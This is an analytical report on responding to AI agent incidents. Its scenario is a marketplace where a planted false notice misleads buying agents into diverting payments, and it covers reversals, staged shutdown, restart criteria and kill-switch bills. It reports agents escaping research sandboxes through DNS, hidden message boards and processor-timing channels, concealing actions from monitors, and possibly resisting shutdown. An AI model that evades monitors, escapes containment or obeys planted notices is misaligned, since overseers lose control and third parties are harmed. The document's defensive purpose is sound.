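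Visa and Mastercard have concentrated on evidence too. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agentic payments on April 18, 2026. According to Mondaq, Visa requires companies that let users pay through agents to register with the network, authenticate each user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced Verifiable Intent, a framework Mastercard developed with Google. The framework combines the user's identity, the user's instructions and the outcome of the purchase in one tamper-resistant record that all parties can consult in a dispute, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

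OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol standardises the messages between an agent and a seller at checkout. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) explains that the seller's payment processor still handles authorisation, collection and refunds. Refunds therefore depend on the seller's policy and the rules of the payment method.

With x402, which Coinbase developed, an agent requests a web resource, receives a price and signs a stablecoin payment, all in one exchange. The signature shows what payment the agent authorized, but not what its owner had asked for. Mohammadkhani and colleagues note that under x402's basic "exact" method, nobody can reverse a payment once it has gone through, and that any refund is a separate payment. That is reasonable for a few cents' worth of data, but not for $200 of stock bought from a stranger.

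### Revoking consent and settling disputes

A record of consent is more useful for disputing a payment later than for stopping it. AP2 recommends short expiry times and says that the software around a shopping agent should let users manage their active mandates. Managing them from a separate app, such as a bank's, is outside its scope. During an outbreak, a firm might therefore have to cancel mandates through the same system that runs the deceived agent. Asking the bank or wallet provider to refuse the agent's requests would be safer, because it protects the firm even if a signed mandate remains valid.

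AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 doesn't specify how to resolve one, how long anyone must keep the records or how to retrieve them. A signature also doesn't show whether the agent did what its user wanted. TinyFish's *Market Pulse* gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $500 with travel companies and books the wrong flight. The account was valid, the agent stayed within its limit and the airline did nothing wrong. A chargeback system that only checks whether the cardholder authorised the payment can't resolve such a dispute well.

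*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes asking separately whether the agent took the recorded actions and whether those actions satisfied the user's instructions. It is a draft from one vendor, but the distinction is useful. In the false-notice case, the firm would have paid a thief even if every signature was genuine and every record accurate.

Better records may even make it harder for the firms to recover their money. A signed mandate helps a user whose agent exceeded a limit, because it shows the limit. If the agent stayed within its limits, the same mandate helps the seller or the bank argue that the user authorised the payment. Greenwood, in *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, finds no definitive ruling on who is responsible when an agent buys something its user didn't want.

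American Express has gone further than the others and agreed to cover some of these losses. Mușat (2026) reports in *American Express’s ACE Developer Kit* that the company will protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's error, if the agent submitted the user's authenticated instructions. It will also protect sellers from the resulting chargebacks. It treats purchases by a compromised agent as fraud instead. An agent that acted on a false notice could fall into either category, because its software worked normally but a criminal supplied the information. The firms would want to know which applies before relying on the protection.

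### Holding money until delivery

An escrow avoids some of these arguments by holding the buyer's money until they get what they paid for. Coinbase and Shopify's Commerce Payments Protocol does this with stablecoins. A program on a blockchain holds the money until an operator either releases it to the seller or cancels the payment. If the operator does neither before a deadline, the buyer can take the money back without anyone's permission.

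Mohammadkhani and colleagues add rules for connecting such an escrow to a seller's booking or ordering system. The main difficulty is that a seller might deliver just as the buyer reclaims the money. They therefore require the seller to commit to delivery at least M before the escrow expires, where

M = T_s + T_i + T_f + δ.

Here T_s is the time the operator needs to send the release order, T_i is the time until the blockchain includes it, T_f is the time from then until it is final, and δ allows for differences between clocks. If these were 60, 30, 10 and 20 seconds, M would be two minutes. If the escrow expired at noon, the seller would have to commit by 11:58.

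In the marketplace, the thief would receive nothing until the operator accepted that he had delivered something. This is a real obstacle for a thief with no goods, and unlike a twenty-minute hold, it doesn't depend on anyone discovering the fraud quickly. But he might fake a delivery record. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that their receipt shows only what the seller's system reported, and that the buyer has to trust the operator. They also work for the company that would run the marketplace, and they haven't yet published measurements of a working system.

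### Knight Capital and the cancellation of trades

Stock exchanges have long had to decide when to cancel trades made by faulty software. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, began using new code that its staff had failed to install on one of eight servers. That server still contained an old program, which the new orders reactivated. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight's system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Knight lost more than $460 million.

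Most of the trades stood. When an event affected 20 or more stocks, the rules at the time let exchanges cancel only trades priced at least 30% away from a reference price. Only six stocks had trades that qualified. Investors rescued Knight with $400 million within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

The rule was harsh on Knight but fair to the people who had traded with it. Many of them would have resold the shares or made other trades that relied on the first ones, so cancelling the original trades could have caused them losses through no fault of their own. The 30% threshold protected everyone except those who had traded at prices so far from normal that they should have suspected a mistake.

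Exchanges had also learned to set a threshold in advance for cancelling trades. In response to the crash of May 6, 2010, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones. They chose the 60% threshold only after the crash, so traders couldn't have known which of their purchases would be cancelled. The SEC approved clearer rules a few months later.

The diverted payments in the marketplace are for normal amounts, so a price rule wouldn't catch them. The marketplace could instead use a different test, such as cancelling any payment to an account that the named supplier had never confirmed. An honest seller could easily avoid cancellation by confirming its account, and the thief couldn't claim to have relied on the payment in good faith.

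### Reversing transfers on a blockchain

In June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by software on the Ethereum blockchain, and took 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million at the time. The fund's code prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about four weeks. The delay worked as a hold period, although nobody had designed it for that purpose.

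Ethereum's developers first proposed a freeze but abandoned it after researchers found that it would have exposed the network to another attack. In July, most of the computers running Ethereum adopted a software change that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Supporters argued that this returned stolen property and that the community was free to change its own software. Opponents replied that the attacker had used the fund's code as written, and that if a majority could reverse this transfer, it could reverse any other. Some of them kept running the unchanged version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the transfer was never reversed.

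A similar dispute followed the theft of about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, in May 2025. Sui's validators, the organisations that process its transactions, refused any from the attacker's addresses. This froze around $162 million, which the validators later voted by a large majority to return. The attacker had already moved most of the rest to Ethereum, where Sui's validators had no power. Critics objected that just over a hundred validators had shown they could block anyone's money.

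The critics have a point, but the same power made recovery possible. For the marketplace, scale is the more practical problem. Thousands of people had a stake in these thefts, which were large enough to justify weeks of public argument. Nobody will change a blockchain's software to recover $15,000, so firms should treat ordinary blockchain payments as irreversible unless they use an escrow or a coin whose issuer can freeze it.

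### The cost of reviewing claims

Chan and colleagues expect that reviewing requests to reverse agents' actions could take a lot of human or AI labour. For a sense of scale, Visa processed 106 million card disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (Maruccia, 2026, *Visa processed 106 million disputes last year*).

If firms disputed 0.1% of the marketplace's purchases, it would receive 144 claims a day. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take 48 hours of work a day, or six full-time employees. If an hour of their time cost $40, each claim would cost about $13 to review, which is a lot for a $200 purchase. The marketplace could charge that as a fee and return it when a claim succeeds. The fee would discourage weak claims, but it would also make honest claims over small amounts not worth filing.

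AI could do some of the reading, and Visa is introducing tools that summarise evidence and draft responses. But claimants write much of that evidence, and it could mislead a model just as the notice misled the buying agents. A person should probably make the final decision on large or unusual claims.

Chan and colleagues also point out that sellers find it hard to predict demand if the rate at which buyers undo orders can vary widely. A seller might raise prices or wait to ship until the buyer can no longer cancel. Waiting is easy with a twenty-minute hold but not with a 120-day chargeback period, so a seller facing chargebacks has to build the expected losses into its prices.

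### Whether refunds make firms careless

The more serious objection is that refunds, like easy rollback, may make firms less careful. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring users to pay a premium, a deductible (a fixed amount of each loss) or a co-payment (a share of it), as insurers do.

The size of the co-payment matters. Suppose a firm can phone a supplier to check new bank details at a cost of $5, and that 5% of such changes are false. On a $200 payment, the call prevents an expected loss of

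0.05 × $200 = $10.

A firm that bears the whole loss will make the call, but one that gets a full refund saves $5 by skipping it. With a co-payment of share c, the call costs the firm $5 and saves it $10 × c, so calling is worthwhile only if c is more than 50%. With a co-payment of 10%, the firm would still skip the call, as it would with a full refund.

Even a firm that received no refund might take too little care, because a deceived agent also passes the notice to other firms' agents, and the firm doesn't pay for their losses. A co-payment can't fix this, but the marketplace could refuse refunds to firms that skip the phone call. Checking whether a firm made the call is easier than checking whether it was careful in general. Chan and colleagues also raise the possibility of making access to reversals depend on how reliable an agent is.

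Liability can also be shared between institutions. The UK's reimbursement rules split the cost equally between the sender's bank and the recipient's bank, and let the sender's bank deduct up to £100 from most refunds. The even split gives the recipient's bank a reason to find and close accounts that thieves use, which the victim can't do. By the same reasoning, when an agent causes a loss, whichever party could have prevented it most cheaply would bear a share. That party might be the operator that ignored a warning, the platform that accepted an unverified account, or the bank that opened the account.

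### False claims

Mekkaoui's *Chargebacks* describes the growing problem of "friendly fraud", in which a real customer receives the goods but disputes the payment. Agents create a new excuse for this. A firm that regrets a purchase can blame its agent, and much of the evidence is in the firm's own logs.

Card networks look for false fraud claims by comparing purchases. Under Visa's rules, a seller can defeat a claim by showing earlier undisputed purchases with matching details, such as the same device or internet address. This may work badly for agents. A deceived agent uses the same server and account as it did for its legitimate purchases, so a genuine claim could look exactly like a false one. Telling them apart would require logs of what the agent read before it paid, and those logs should come from a system that the claimant can't edit.

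A dishonest firm could also collect twice. Suppose it has 20 agents pay a total of $4,000 to an account it secretly owns, then reports the payments as fraud. It keeps the $4,000 and receives another $4,000 in refunds. A 10% co-payment would only reduce its profit to $3,600, and a claim fee that the marketplace returns after a successful claim would cost it nothing. The marketplace could deter this much better by verifying who owns each account before releasing money to it, and by paying refunds only after trying to recover the money from that owner.

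## Shutting down in stages and restarting

Even if the firms recover their money, 32 deceived agents are still buying. When the firms screened the marketplace at minute 60, they isolated 322 agents and left 678 running, including these 32. Screening again won't find them if they all escape it for the same reason. The marketplace may then have to shut down all 678 agents, clean whatever they share and restart them.

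### What a sudden stop breaks

Suppose an agent takes 30 seconds to complete an order, from reserving the stock to paying for it. Each agent buys once every ten minutes, so at any moment about

678 × 0.5/10 ≈ 34

agents are in the middle of an order. If someone cuts them off at that moment, 34 suppliers are left holding stock for buyers who have gone silent. At $40 of staff time each, sorting this out costs $1,360.

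A sudden stop also affects systems that rely on the agents. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulated financial institution, stopping every agent would end the warnings about excessive positions but leave the positions open.

Investigators may also lose evidence. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a US government workshop in May 2026 noted that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. The agent's memory when it stops may be the only record of why it believed the notice.

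### An order of shutdown

A staged shutdown avoids most of this damage. The marketplace could take six steps:

1. Block new tasks. This interrupts nothing already under way, and from then on the amount of unfinished work can only shrink.
2. Block irreversible actions. Here that means payments to accounts that the supplier hasn't confirmed. Other payments continue for now, so that agents can finish their open orders.
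3. Cut external access, such as email and other marketplaces. An agent that finds its payments blocked may look for another route, so this has to follow quickly. The marketplace leaves open only the connections that agents need for the next step.
4. Bring running work to a safe state. Each agent either completes its order or cancels it and releases the stock. After a deadline of perhaps two minutes, staff take over whatever remains.
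5. Stop inference. The agents can no longer make decisions. If the marketplace did this earlier, it would strand the 34 open orders.
6. Preserve state. Staff copy each agent's memory, pending work and logs before anyone switches off a machine. The copy stays accurate because the agent is no longer changing anything.

If an agent might erase its own traces, staff should also take a quick copy at the start, as the AWS guide recommends.

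How early the second step happens matters more than how long the whole shutdown takes. Suppose all six steps take ten minutes. The 32 agents divert about $640 if the marketplace blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts within the first minute, but at least $6,400 if it blocks them last.

### When to skip the stages

Stopping everything at once is better when the harm done during an orderly shutdown would exceed the cost of the mess. If agents do h dollars of harm a minute, a staged shutdown takes d minutes longer than a sudden one to block that harm, and the mess costs m dollars, the marketplace should skip the stages when

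h × d > m.

The 32 deceived agents divert a total of $640 a minute and the mess costs $1,360, so a staged shutdown is worthwhile if it delays the block by less than about two minutes. If the marketplace had shut down all 1,000 agents before the screening, 320 of them would have been diverting a total of $6,400 a minute. About 50 orders would have been open, so the mess would have cost $2,000 and the acceptable delay would have been only 19 seconds.

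Operators need to plan a staged shutdown before an outbreak. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from workshop participants that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, advises operators to draw up a decision tree in advance, showing what they can isolate without breaking production and what harm doing nothing would cause.

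The formula assumes that the agents aren't resisting shutdown. In the fourth step, the agents clean up after themselves, and an agent trying to avoid shutdown could use those two minutes to copy itself or hide instructions for later. Operators should also skip this step if their monitors have failed, because they can't tell whether an agent is finishing an order or doing something else.

### Grading the response

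Shutting down the marketplace has little effect on anyone outside it, but some shutdowns would harm the public. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three classes of response to incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly.

| Class | Scale of the response | If the incident is accidental | If an AI is working against people |
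|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting national networks | Cutting networks and access to computing power |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production |

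Circuit breakers, which trip automatically and are easy to reset, are the response to accidents. They suit incidents in which systems interact too quickly or depend on each other too closely. For an AI that adapts to each countermeasure, Gruetzemacher instead recommends escalating in steps. Officials would authorise each step separately, with more senior officials approving more severe steps, and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

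Gruetzemacher suggests choosing a class of response only when the incident is doing about as much damage as that response would. A Class 2 response could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe, and automatic breakers are generally unsuitable. The damage comparison is sensible in principle, but officials would have to estimate both kinds of damage within hours, with no previous case to guide them.

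The marketplace needs only a Class 0 response, and its outbreak isn't a loss of control in Gruetzemacher's sense. The outbreak also shows a gap in the division between accidents and adversaries. It looks accidental because the agents aren't working against anyone, but a human thief is acting as an adversary and can send a new notice after a restart. Gruetzemacher expects accidental dynamics to stop once someone breaks the links between systems, but the false notice would remain in the agents' memory.

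Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are unclear and that the framework doesn't cover detection, including how to tell an accident from an attack. If responders can't tell which it is, they should probably assume an attack when they plan the restart, because that requires them to prove the threat is gone before they relax any restrictions.

The paper's most useful advice for ordinary operators is to neutralise the threat before relaxing containment. Otherwise the restart restores the conditions that existed before the shutdown. Gruetzemacher also suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis.

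### What the US agencies recommend

NIST, NSA and CISA published more practical advice on October 16, 2026. Three of their ten voluntary practices cover response and recovery. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", the US administration's term for it. National Law Review summarises the three practices.

The fifth practice is to preserve evidence. Developers should keep the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), saved checkpoints, network logs and the tool calls that their controls rejected, as far as the investigation requires. Rejected calls show what an agent was attempting. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, because a related model might share the same blind spots.

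The sixth is to shut down the unwanted activity. Developers should stop the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, revoke the credentials the agents accessed, and close the routes they could use to return, such as hidden communication channels. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover monitors that fail or have been tampered with.

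Seventh, when restarting, developers should rebuild from verified copies, confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should also record what risk remains and who accepted it.

After an incident during training, recovery should also avoid reinforcing the behaviour that led to the incident or making later misbehaviour harder to detect. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, so if an escape earned one and stays in the training data, the model may learn to escape. Punishing only the escapes that monitors caught could be just as harmful, because the model might learn to avoid the monitors.

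Some of the advice fits the marketplace well, but the outbreak wouldn't count as a "control incident" under the agencies' definition. That definition excludes actions that an adversary directed the agent to take, and here the thief used the notice to tell the agents where to send the money.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises this exclusion and argues that the document helps developers more than the organisations their agents harm. The article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. The document is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but none of these outside parties was doing either at the time.

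A developer can revoke only the credentials it controls. If an agent has created an access token inside another company's system, that company has to find and revoke it, perhaps long after the agent created it. OpenAI told Australia's government about one breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm another. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days. Under that policy, logs from the day of the breach would have been deleted six days after OpenAI's notice in the first case, and before Google's confirmation in the second.

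The criticism is fair, although the agencies do tell developers to notify affected parties, including those that were not the agent's final target. Victims need to know what to do before and after developers notify them. Keeping access logs for a year would be a cheap first step.

### How OpenAI paused and restarted work

OpenAI had to make many of these decisions before the agencies published their advice. It paused work twice between July and October 2026, and each time it resumed some activities before others.

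| Date | Paused | Continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Frontier models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | A restricted way to run code, then individual jobs |
| Announced August 18 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and the largest planned run | Smaller training runs, other research, work on customer products |
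| August 28 | Some smaller experimental runs | The largest run |
| After September 20 | Training and tool use of the most capable models | Security tests of the research environment |
| October 1 | Live internet access during frontier training | Training and internal use of frontier models |

OpenAI first paused every job with the abilities that had made the attack possible, whether or not it had misbehaved. It then reviewed the jobs one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the secured environments before other work, which makes sense because that research could help make the rest safe. It applied the strictest requirements to cybersecurity research, including work on Astra, a model it thought might have critical hacking abilities.

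OpenAI made a separate decision to keep its largest run on hold. It used smaller training runs to see how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. These resemble the trial calls of a half-open circuit breaker. Fortune reported that other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. Still, OpenAI said that it had delayed research and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

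OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, after putting the new requirements in place. Twenty-three days later, a research agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS. The requirements had included stronger network isolation, which addressed this kind of problem, but OpenAI had missed the DNS route.

Replaying an incident, as the agencies advise, shows whether the new controls would stop the last escape, but it can't show that there are no other ways to escape.

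For the October restart, OpenAI searched harder for unknown routes by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that these environments still had some outside connections for measurements, logging and authentication, and the agents found flaws in almost every one that gave them limited internet access. In another test, agents in separate environments exchanged information without a network connection or shared file, using tiny differences in how quickly a shared processor retrieved data, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

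OpenAI resumed frontier training on October 1 on the condition that models use only stored copies of web pages. The company said it had fixed the flaws it found. The Tribune quotes the company as saying it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is a weaker claim than saying the agents couldn't get out, but it is probably the most that such tests can support.

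Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model from the September incident and planned to start a new run with more testing. According to the same report, OpenAI had misread some alerts. When an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, OpenAI took this as a sign that the agent had failed to reach the outside, even though its requests had gone out. A monitor with this fault would classify every unsuccessful escape attempt as harmless until one succeeded.

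Outsiders have confirmed little of this. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

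OpenAI had followed a similar sequence on a smaller scale earlier in the year. It noticed unwanted behaviour in a model that a limited group of staff were using, so it paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and restored access under monitoring. This was much easier because few people depended on the model.

### Anthropic's narrower pause

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, on August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

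Anthropic blamed its own incidents mainly on operational failures. In one case, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. If that explanation is right, halting external evaluations removed the setting where the failures happened, and a broader pause would have added little. OpenAI knew less about its problem in July. Its agents had been using hidden message boards for months, so it had good reason to pause every job with similar abilities.

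A narrow pause disrupts less, but it depends on the right diagnosis. In the marketplace, if the firms know that the notice spread only through the inbox, they can close the inbox and let purchases continue. If they aren't sure, they should pause more than the inbox.

### Restarting in batches

Suppose the marketplace has shut down all 678 agents and tried to remove the notice, but the clean-up has missed the copies in the memory of the 32 compromised agents. A half-open breaker would now let a few agents run as a trial. If the marketplace picks n of them at random, the chance that none is compromised is

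C(646, n) / C(678, n),

where C(a, n) is the number of ways to choose n agents from a. The last column of the table allows for an imperfect test that reveals each compromised agent only half the time.

| Agents in the batch | Chance that none is compromised | Chance of passing if the test catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 79% |
| 25 | 29% | 55% |
| 50 | 8% | 30% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 8% |

A batch of ten would therefore probably pass by luck. Even with a perfect test, ten clean results would not be enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, that a quarter of all the agents were compromised.

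How the marketplace chooses the batch can matter as much as the batch's size. Suppose the 32 compromised agents all belong to two firms, and every remaining agent at those firms reads a supplier list containing the thief's account number. A random batch of 40 would include no agents from either firm about 14% of the time, while a batch with one agent from each of the 40 firms would always include two compromised agents.

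The trial also has to last long enough. As in the stand-down drill, about 5% of agents that pay at random moments would look inactive over half an hour. A longer trial would catch more of these agents, but it won't reveal one that follows the notice only when it pays a monthly invoice.

During the first trial, agents should be able to pay but not to write to each other, and the marketplace should hold their payments in a queue. A compromised agent then can't spread the notice or lose money. But this trial won't show whether the notice is still in a shared inbox, because no agent is reading messages. The marketplace therefore needs a second trial with messages on before it lets agents pay new suppliers again.

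The first batch of 50 will probably fail because it will contain two or three compromised agents on average. If staff removed only those and continued, about 30 compromised agents would remain among the rest. Staff should instead stop the whole batch, find out how the compromised agents in it passed the screening, and use what they learn to test all 678 again.

A cautious restart is also fairly cheap. Suppose the marketplace runs 50 agents for half an hour, adds 200 for another half-hour and then starts the rest. This delays 3,168 purchases. If 10% of them fell through, and each was worth $10 more to the buyer than the next best offer, the delay would cost about $3,200. If the marketplace instead restarted all the agents at once while the notice was still circulating, the 32 compromised agents and those they converted would divert $44,800 in the first half-hour.

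A restart can also cause a rush of orders. After a three-hour shutdown, the 678 agents would have about 12,200 orders waiting. Placing them all at once could overwhelm suppliers and trip any breaker that counts payments. Each batch of agents should work through its backlog gradually and discard orders that the firm no longer needs.

### Who signs the restart

The people approving a restart need criteria that they agreed on before the shutdown, because each hour of waiting delays over $800,000 of purchases and the pressure to reopen will grow. For the marketplace, I would require all of the following:

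- Staff have found the source of the notice and removed it from every inbox, supplier list and agent's memory.
- Every agent starts from a copy that predates the notice.
- The monitors, logs, payment checks and stop controls have all passed a test since the shutdown.
- Test agents that receive the original notice, and several reworded versions, can't pay the account it names.
- A batch of at least 50 agents, with at least one from every firm, has run for half an hour with messages off and another half-hour with messages on, without attempting a diverted payment.

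Before the agents restart, the engineers who ran the tests must sign that the agents and controls passed, and a senior executive must sign to accept the remaining risk. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise say that developers should resume work only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. In the marketplace, an executive at each firm would sign for that firm's agents, and a marketplace executive would sign for the shared inbox and payment system. If one firm refuses to sign, its agents stay off while the other firms' agents restart.

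The marketplace earns nothing while purchases are stopped, so its executive has a reason to approve a restart too early. Someone with no responsibility for sales, such as the head of security or an outside auditor, should be able to veto the restart. Stopping the agents again should be much easier. Anyone on duty who sees a diverted payment should be able to stop the batch without a signature.

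## Legal duties and powers to stop agents

No law sets rules for stopping and restarting agents, so the marketplace had to write its own. Legislators have now proposed several such laws, and the phrase "kill switch" covers three different obligations: to be able to stop one's own agents, to report incidents to an authority, and to obey an official who orders a halt. A law can impose any of these without the others. If the forty firms only had to be able to stop their agents, none would have to do so during an outbreak. If they only had to report, an official would learn about the outbreak but couldn't end it. An official's order would achieve little if a firm had never built a way to stop its agents.

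### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026 that contains all three. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a draft dated July 13, applies to a company that meets three tests:

- It runs an AI system whose development used computing power worth over $100 million at US cloud prices, or runs a product that includes such a system.
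- It offers that system to others through a hosted service or similar means.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

The largest developers would meet these tests, and a few companies that sell agents built on someone else's model might too. The forty firms would not, because they use their agents only for their own purchases. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year, so coverage could change considerably.

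DHS would have to require these companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also lists throttling as a requirement, but the bill's text only tells DHS to consider it. DHS would also only have to consider disabling single capabilities and moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This is a weakness, because a company that only suspects a problem is more likely to use a mild response than a full shutdown.

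The bill also doesn't limit how long a stop can take or mention drills. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could excuse a switch that failed in an emergency, as long as the company repaired it in that time.

Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. This includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The diverted payments in the marketplace would take about three and a half days to reach $100 million. But three other kinds of incident would count regardless of damage: interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealing an action or capability from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. A developer whose model handles millions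 of sessions a day might have to report such incidents constantly, and DHS would have to work out which ones mattered.

Once a covered incident occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of the four required actions, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and logs, notify users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance and report to Congress.

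The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary didn't decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. The bill gives the company's customers none of these rights. If an order took the model behind all 1,000 buying agents offline for a week, it would delay about $200 million of purchases, and the forty firms would have to rely on the developer to contest the order.

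Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, each day of defiance could cost as much as the system earns in about 15 days. The same penalty would deter a much larger developer less.

The bill might not cover the July attack on Hugging Face, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. DHS could argue that an attack on another company's live systems is no longer part of a test. The bill's definition of red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment supports this argument, but the bill does not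 define "other structured testing". A clearer rule would exempt only effects that stay inside the test environment.

On November 26, 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Otherwise he would have to introduce it again.

### The Senate bill and other US proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler rule in September 2026. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), his AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the company decide when to use it. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* describes the switch as a way to slow or halt a lab's own agents. The bill would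 therefore give federal officials no power to order a halt.

Kennedy asked the Senate on September 16 to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and suggested that a committee study the risks first. Kennedy rejected that suggestion as a delay. Paul's concern is fair for a broad mandate, though a narrow definition of "advanced" would resolve much of it. His objection ended the attempt without a vote, so the episode gives little indication of how many senators support the idea. Still, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported a day earlier that senators in both parties expected none of the pending AI bills to move.

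Other proposals differ mostly in who would decide on a halt. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic has drafted a bill under which independent evaluators would report a serious risk within 72 hours and the Commerce Department would take the evidence to a federal judge.

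| Proposal | Ground for a halt | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Left to the company | The company |
| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | Risk of $1 billion in damage, or of killing or injuring more than 50 people | A federal judge |

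The FRONTIER Act would let officials act before anyone is hurt, while the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident first. Anthropic's draft offers the most protection against a mistaken order, but it concerns the release of models and may not apply to agents that are already running.

Senate leaders have been negotiating a further bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the bill might let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable care, send government auditors to test their products, and involve federal courts when the government wants to block a model. President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, so all of these proposals are unlikely to become law while he is in office.

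### The European Union's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

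Under the "safe state" wording in Article 14, killing an agent's process isn't always enough. If the agent controls a chemical pump, for example, killing the process with the valve open wouldn't meet the requirement. Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly a system must stop or what to do about tasks it has already handed to other agents.

Under a separate article, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them, and must suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. The EU duty to suspend use goes further than the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require a company to be able to stop a system but to do so only when an official ordered it. Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days and sooner in the most serious cases.

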